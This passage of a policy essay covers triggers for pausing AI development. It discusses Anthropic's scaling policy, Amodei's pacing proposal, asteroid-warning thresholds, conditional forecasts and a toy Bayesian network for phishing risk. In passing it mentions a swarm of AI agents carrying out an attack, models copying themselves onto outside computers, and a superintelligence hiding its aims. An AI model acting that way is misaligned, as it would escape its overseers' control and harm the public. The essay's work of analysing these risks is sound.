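The person writing in 2020 had less to lose by being strict, but also knew less. Suppose they expected some ability to appear in 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Finding that ability in a model should then multiply people's estimated odds of an accident by eight. If researchers later find it in 75% of safe models, it should multiply those odds by less than 1.1, and the ability would no longer justify a pause. People choosing triggers today know what has happened since 2020, so they may pick events that support the response they already want, and nobody compiles a list of the events people feared in 2020 that never happened.

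Rules that companies wrote down are better evidence than imagined ones. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024, the company decided that its original level didn't call for ASL-3 safeguards, and explained that it had set the threshold partly to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were. That is a claim about evidence, and the person who set a threshold in 2020 might accept it. The main reason for dropping the pause in 2026 was that competitors would continue. A strict author in 2020 could have foreseen that competitors would do this, and would have had to decide then whether it was an excuse.

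### Pacing together

If competitors are the obstacle, the obvious remedy is for everyone to accept the same limits. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed this, calling it pacing. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer, and the swarm of agents had carried out its attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

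The plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself unconditionally only to the first, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The first step lets people outside the company see the measurements, as the Office for National Statistics could in the Bank of England's case, but it doesn't slow anything down. Without that outside view, no company could trust another's claim to be keeping to a limit.

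The second step may be illegal in the United States without the government's help. An article in Lawfare explains that if a court considered a coordinated pause to be an agreement to restrict output, it would hold the pause unlawful without weighing its benefits. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. All of them resume once they have dealt with the danger and met defined safety thresholds. Companies would face more legal risk if they committed more firmly to such a scheme, but firmer commitments would also make it worth joining.

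A joint trigger would make responding easier, since no company would lose customers to the others, but it would not by itself give the companies a good reason to declare that a model had failed. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, if one developer's model failed, its rivals would have to stop too, so a company that had fallen behind might welcome a failure, while the leader would want to avoid one. Whoever runs the tests would need to be independent of both companies.

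Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. A limit on everyone's speed tends to preserve the leader's position. This is a good reason to have a government set and enforce the limit, but a weaker reason to think the limit is unnecessary.

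In a second essay on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved towards legislation by outlining five principles for a law, including risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a "significantly more powerful" model to build its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

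If a company needed 90 days to build each generation, a 60-day wait would reduce the number of generations per year by 40%, and a 14-day wait by 13%. The wait doesn't depend on showing that the new model is dangerous, so developers have no reason to play down its danger to avoid the wait. But they do have a reason to argue that it isn't "significantly" more powerful, or to split one large improvement into several small ones. A law could add up all improvements since the last wait, but regulators would still need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

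Anthropic also slowed down on its own. According to Nolan, it delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models to improve safety. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had triggered the decision. Anthropic thus paused at its own discretion, as version 3.1 had said it could, nine months after dropping its implied promise to pause.

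Anthropic's delay weakens the claim that a company can't afford to slow down alone. Its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But six weeks is short, and investors may have been buying because of weekend rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The delay also isn't evidence that Anthropic would obey a rule it disagreed with, because its leaders chose the timing and can choose when to resume.

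Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He believes that people can build AI safely, but says "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This action threshold has no test, since it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe AI can be built safely, because Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if good practice can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If so, Anthropic's leaders would have to recognize that the condition for stopping had been met, even though they are among those with the most to lose by recognizing it.

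The roadmap now includes a goal on the pace of AI development. Anthropic can meet it by publishing either a proposal for how governments could limit that pace or an explanation of why it decided not to make one. The deadline is January 15, 2027.

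## Statements that give both a probability and a trigger

Astronomers who watch for dangerous asteroids publish both a probability and an action, whereas Hubinger's "more than 10% within the next decade" gives only a probability and most if-then commitments give only an action. The astronomers' system issued its first formal warning in January 2025, about the asteroid 2024 YR4.

### An asteroid at 3.1%

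The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers and modellers, estimates the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth. Space agencies plan the response through the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG). In 2017, SMPAG agreed on the thresholds in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*:

| Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact | Response |
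|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | Over 10 metres | Any | IAWN issues a warning |
| Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years | SMPAG starts planning possible space missions |
| Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years | Planning for emergencies on the ground begins |

SMPAG describes the 1% figure as a compromise between alarming people too much and warning them too late, and as a number that people and governments can understand. It didn't derive the figure from costs and losses.

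A telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. A month later, the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth on December 22, 2032 passed 1%. According to IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), it was probably 40 to 90 metres across and could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The estimate then rose and fell within four weeks:

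| Date in 2025 | Estimate | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January 29 | 1.3% | IAWN issues its warning, which the UN passes to member states |
| January 31 | 1.3% | SMPAG meets and decides that it is too early for immediate action |
| February 5 | 1.6% | SMPAG meets again and finds it premature to recommend specific missions |
| February 18 | 3.1% (the peak) | None, because the estimate has crossed no further threshold |
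| February 21 | Below 1% | IAWN keeps watching to confirm the fall |
| February 24 | 0.004% | IAWN issues the all-clear |

The rise was less alarming than it looked. Suppose astronomers know that the asteroid's position on the day of the possible impact is within a strip 77 Earths long that includes the Earth. The chance of impact is about 1.3%. If new observations shorten the strip to 32 Earths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.1%. Usually the strip eventually shrinks until it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing. IAWN explained in its first warning that the estimate might reach "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely fall back below 1%. If the 1.3% was accurate, there was at most a 13% chance that the estimate would ever reach 10%, since a higher chance of reaching it would put the overall chance of impact above 1.3%.

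At a meeting on February 4, IAWN (2025) also decided to send its next formal message if the estimate rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April. Because these triggers were already set, nobody had to argue about whether an estimate of 3.1% called for another message.

The thresholds still left room for judgement. The estimated size ranged from below 50 metres to above it, so nobody knew whether the asteroid met the condition for planning missions. SMPAG chose to wait, which carried little risk because better observations were weeks away and the possible impact was almost eight years away. IAWN's *2024 YR4* reports that the James Webb Space Telescope later put the diameter at about 60 metres, so the asteroid had probably met the condition.

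Most of what made this work for the asteroid is missing for AI. Three centres calculated the impact probability from well-tested physics and compared their results, but there is no comparable theory for AI. The observations of 2024 YR4 were public, whereas Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. New observations corrected the asteroid estimate within a month, while a p(doom) of 10% could stand for years without any observation showing that it was too high. Governments and companies also react to forecasts about AI, whereas a forecast has no effect on an asteroid's path.

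A regulator could still copy the approach by announcing in advance the probabilities at which it will monitor, buy the safeguard or pause, although it would lack one thing, a probability estimate that everyone accepts.

### What would change the estimate

People who distrust their own estimate may still be able to say what would change it. For example, someone might say "my estimate is 1% now and 10% if X happens by 2028", where X might be a model copying itself onto outside computers in a test. The 10% is a conditional credence, meaning how likely a person thinks one claim is, assuming another is true.

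For this statement to be consistent, the speaker's estimates with and without X must average 1%, weighted by how likely they think X is, so they can give X at most a 10% chance. A speaker who gives X a 5% chance should lower their estimate to about 0.53% if 2028 passes without it. Someone who raises their p(doom) after every alarming event should also lower it a little when such events don't happen.

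Listeners can use the statement to work out their own triggers. Someone with a break-even probability of 2% should act on X, but someone with a break-even probability of 20% should not. Neither should act on an observation that would move the estimate only from 1% to 1.2%, however much attention it gets.

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people would be in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected a model to match the virologists after 2030, but tests showed that one had done so by April 2025. The experts also thought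 that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders could together bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

Putting a dollar value on the lives at risk turns these estimates into a trigger. Reducing the risk from 1.5% to 0.4% would save at least 1,100 expected lives a year. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so the reduction would be worth at least $11 billion a year. An expert who accepted the estimates could have said in advance, "Once a model matches the virologists, require both measures if they cost less than $11 billion a year." The experts were wrong about when a model would do this, but their estimates of the resulting risk may have been right. A single overall forecast would have combined the two judgements.

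### Searching for informative questions

From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for near-term questions whose answers should change people's minds about AI extinction. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew 75 questions from their answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely extinction by 2100 would be given different answers to these questions. On average, the questions that would resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as AI questions from two forecasting platforms. This is encouraging, but the superforecasters were predicting their own reactions, and the questions may still not be very informative. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public try four of the most informative questions. The outcome to forecast is a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

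In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions resolving by 2030 that would shift their beliefs the most. Neither group changed its views much during the study, and they expected one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 point. Defining the questions was also hard. One reader of the institute's summary asked whether a model would count as able to replicate if its remaining copies could replace one that somebody switched off, or only if it could break into secured computing clusters, which is far harder.

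People can converge this slowly without being stubborn. Ann and Ben should each expect their own credence to stay the same on average, so any convergence they expect has to come from the other person's credence changing. With the regulator's test, Ben expects Ann's credence to rise from 0.5% to an average of 0.62%, and Ann expects Ben's to fall from 5% to an average of 4.1%. So neither expects the test to close more than about a fifth of the gap between them. A flag would widen the gap from 4.5 points to 26, but it would persuade Ann that the safeguard was worth buying. The best question for a regulator is the one most likely to improve a decision, even if the answer leaves people further apart.

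Conditional forecasts can also mislead anyone who reads them as predictions of what a policy would do. Suppose governments will pause AI if, and only if, there is a frightening incident. After an incident, the risk of catastrophe is 40% without a pause and 20% with one. Without an incident, it is 2%. Forecasters would correctly say "20% if governments pause and 2% if they don't", even though pausing after an incident halves the risk. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes fixing this by adding the other relevant variables to the condition. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for AI forecasters. However, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

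### Forecasting smaller disasters

Forecasters could build a track record by predicting AI disasters that enough people would survive to check the forecasts. Harford describes a project that covers disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of the world's population, and suggests that the smaller ones "might well tell us something about larger risks".

The project is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched on September 11, 2026. Four leading AI models research each question and give a probability, and a public dashboard shows the median, with new forecasts every week. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives these estimates for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity:

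| Period | Caused by AI (AIRO) | Caused by AI (human experts) | Any cause (AIRO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% |

Harford's figure for 2050, less than 5%, may come from a later update. The four models' estimates for the same date ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so on the regulator's menu one estimate would lead to monitoring and another to the safeguard. The institute picks models by their scores on an index of AI capabilities, so the median could cross a threshold just because a new model had replaced an old one.

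AIRO also estimates the risk if AI improves unusually fast. When each model assumed a score on the capability index that it had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded by March 2027, the estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%. Someone who trusted AIRO and had a break-even probability of 2% shouldn't treat such a score as a trigger. But Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year.

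A forecaster's good score on small disasters might be weak evidence that their extinction estimate is accurate. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such an event happens, the superforecasters will get the better score, even though superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought extinction much less likely than the experts did. The comparison is rough because the two exercises had different participants, but it suggests that people can agree about small disasters while disagreeing about extinction.

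Extrapolating from the disasters themselves is no easier. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least 1,000 people happen once a decade. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes accidents ten times rarer, one that kills a billion people will happen about once in 10 million years. If it makes them only three times rarer, one will happen about once in 7,300 years. Twenty accidents might be enough to tell these patterns apart, but collecting them would take two centuries, and the pattern they showed might not hold for larger accidents.

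The smaller event and extinction may also have different causes. Forecasters in the survey most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A superintelligence that hid its aims might cause extinction without causing small accidents first. Some forecasters also expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A year with many small accidents could therefore be a reason to raise or lower an estimate of extinction risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats it as an open question whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term existential risk.

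### From a risk limit to a test result

For less extreme harms, analysts can connect a probability to a trigger through a chain of smaller estimates. Jackson and colleagues propose doing this for cyberattacks with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join the variables that affect one another. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. As an example, they break down phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords or sending money, into parts such as how realistic and personal the messages are, how many an attacker can send, and how well defences work. They deliberately do not propose a single definitive threshold.

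A toy network with invented numbers shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose the regulator will accept at most a 2% chance that a new model leads to a huge phishing loss within a year. Criminals are 30% likely to adopt the model widely if it can run a campaign alone, and 5% likely if it can't. The chance of the loss is 10% if they adopt it and 1% if they don't. If testers think the model is 60% likely to have the ability, the chance of adoption is 20% and the overall chance of the loss is 2.8%, which is over the limit. Better email filters that cut the 10% to 4% would lower the overall chance to 1.6%.

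The regulator can also work backwards from a risk of 2%. Without better filters, the risk passes that level once testers think the model is more than 24% likely to have the ability. The regulator can then announce a trigger tied to the test, and anyone can see which estimates it is based on.

Analysts can also update one part of the network without revising the rest. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with little technical skill who used an AI agent to extort 17 organizations in a month in early 2025. By November, a Chinese state-sponsored group was using AI to do 80–90% of the tactical work in its attacks. Reports like these should raise the adoption estimates but needn't affect the estimate of how well filters work.

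The trigger is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it. If the chance of the loss without adoption were 0.5% instead of 1%, the 24% would become 43%. Analysts can improve such guesses for phishing by studying past attacks, but a network for human extinction would need estimates that nobody has data for.

### The three advisers in full

Ann, Ben and Carla can now replace "act above 2%" with complete statements. They agree that the accident would cost 1,000 units. They also agree that monitoring would cost 0.2 units and remove 10% of the risk, the safeguard would cost 10 and remove 50%, and the pause would cost 90 and remove 90%. Monitoring is therefore the best option when the chance of an accident is between 0.2% and 2.45%, the safeguard between 2.45% and 20%, and the pause above 20%. All three accept that the test flags 80% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. Each estimates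 the chance of an accident within ten years if the regulator does nothing, and assumes that the regulator can choose again after the test.

Ann would write, "I put the chance at 0.5%, so the regulator should monitor for now. If the test flags a danger, I'll put it at 3.9%, and the regulator should buy the safeguard. If the result is clear, I'll put it at 0.1%, and the regulator should do nothing."

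Ben would write, "I put the chance at 5%, so the regulator should buy the safeguard now. After a flag, I'd put it at 30%, and the regulator should pause. After a clear result, I'd put it at 1.2%, and monitoring would be enough."

Carla would write, "I can't narrow the chance further than 0.1% to 20%, so I'd choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is the safeguard. After a flag my range would be 0.8% to 67%, and the regulator should pause. After a clear result it would be 0.02% to 5.3%, and the regulator should still want the safeguard."

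Some of these disagreements were hidden when the safeguard was the only action available, because Ann and Ben could both accept "act only if flagged". With more actions to choose from, Ann would ask for the safeguard after a flag and Ben would ask for a pause. Ben and Carla give the same advice today and after a flag, but they disagree if the result is clear. Ben then relies on his 1.2%, while Carla still worries about the top of her range. She narrowly prefers the safeguard, because her largest regret would be 9.9 units with it and 11.3 with monitoring.

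All this takes 13 numbers and a decision rule, compared with one number for "act above 2%". If the advisers also disagreed about the nine numbers they share, they would need 31. Few people would read it all, and a journalist could still reduce Ben's statement to "30% risk of disaster". Ben could shorten it himself to "5% now, so buy the safeguard; 30% after a flag, so pause." That leaves out the stakes, but people who disagree with him about them can still use his probabilities.

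The regulator may also lose an agreement by being explicit. Ann might have supported the test when a flag meant buying the safeguard but might oppose it once she knows Ben would use the same flag to demand a pause.
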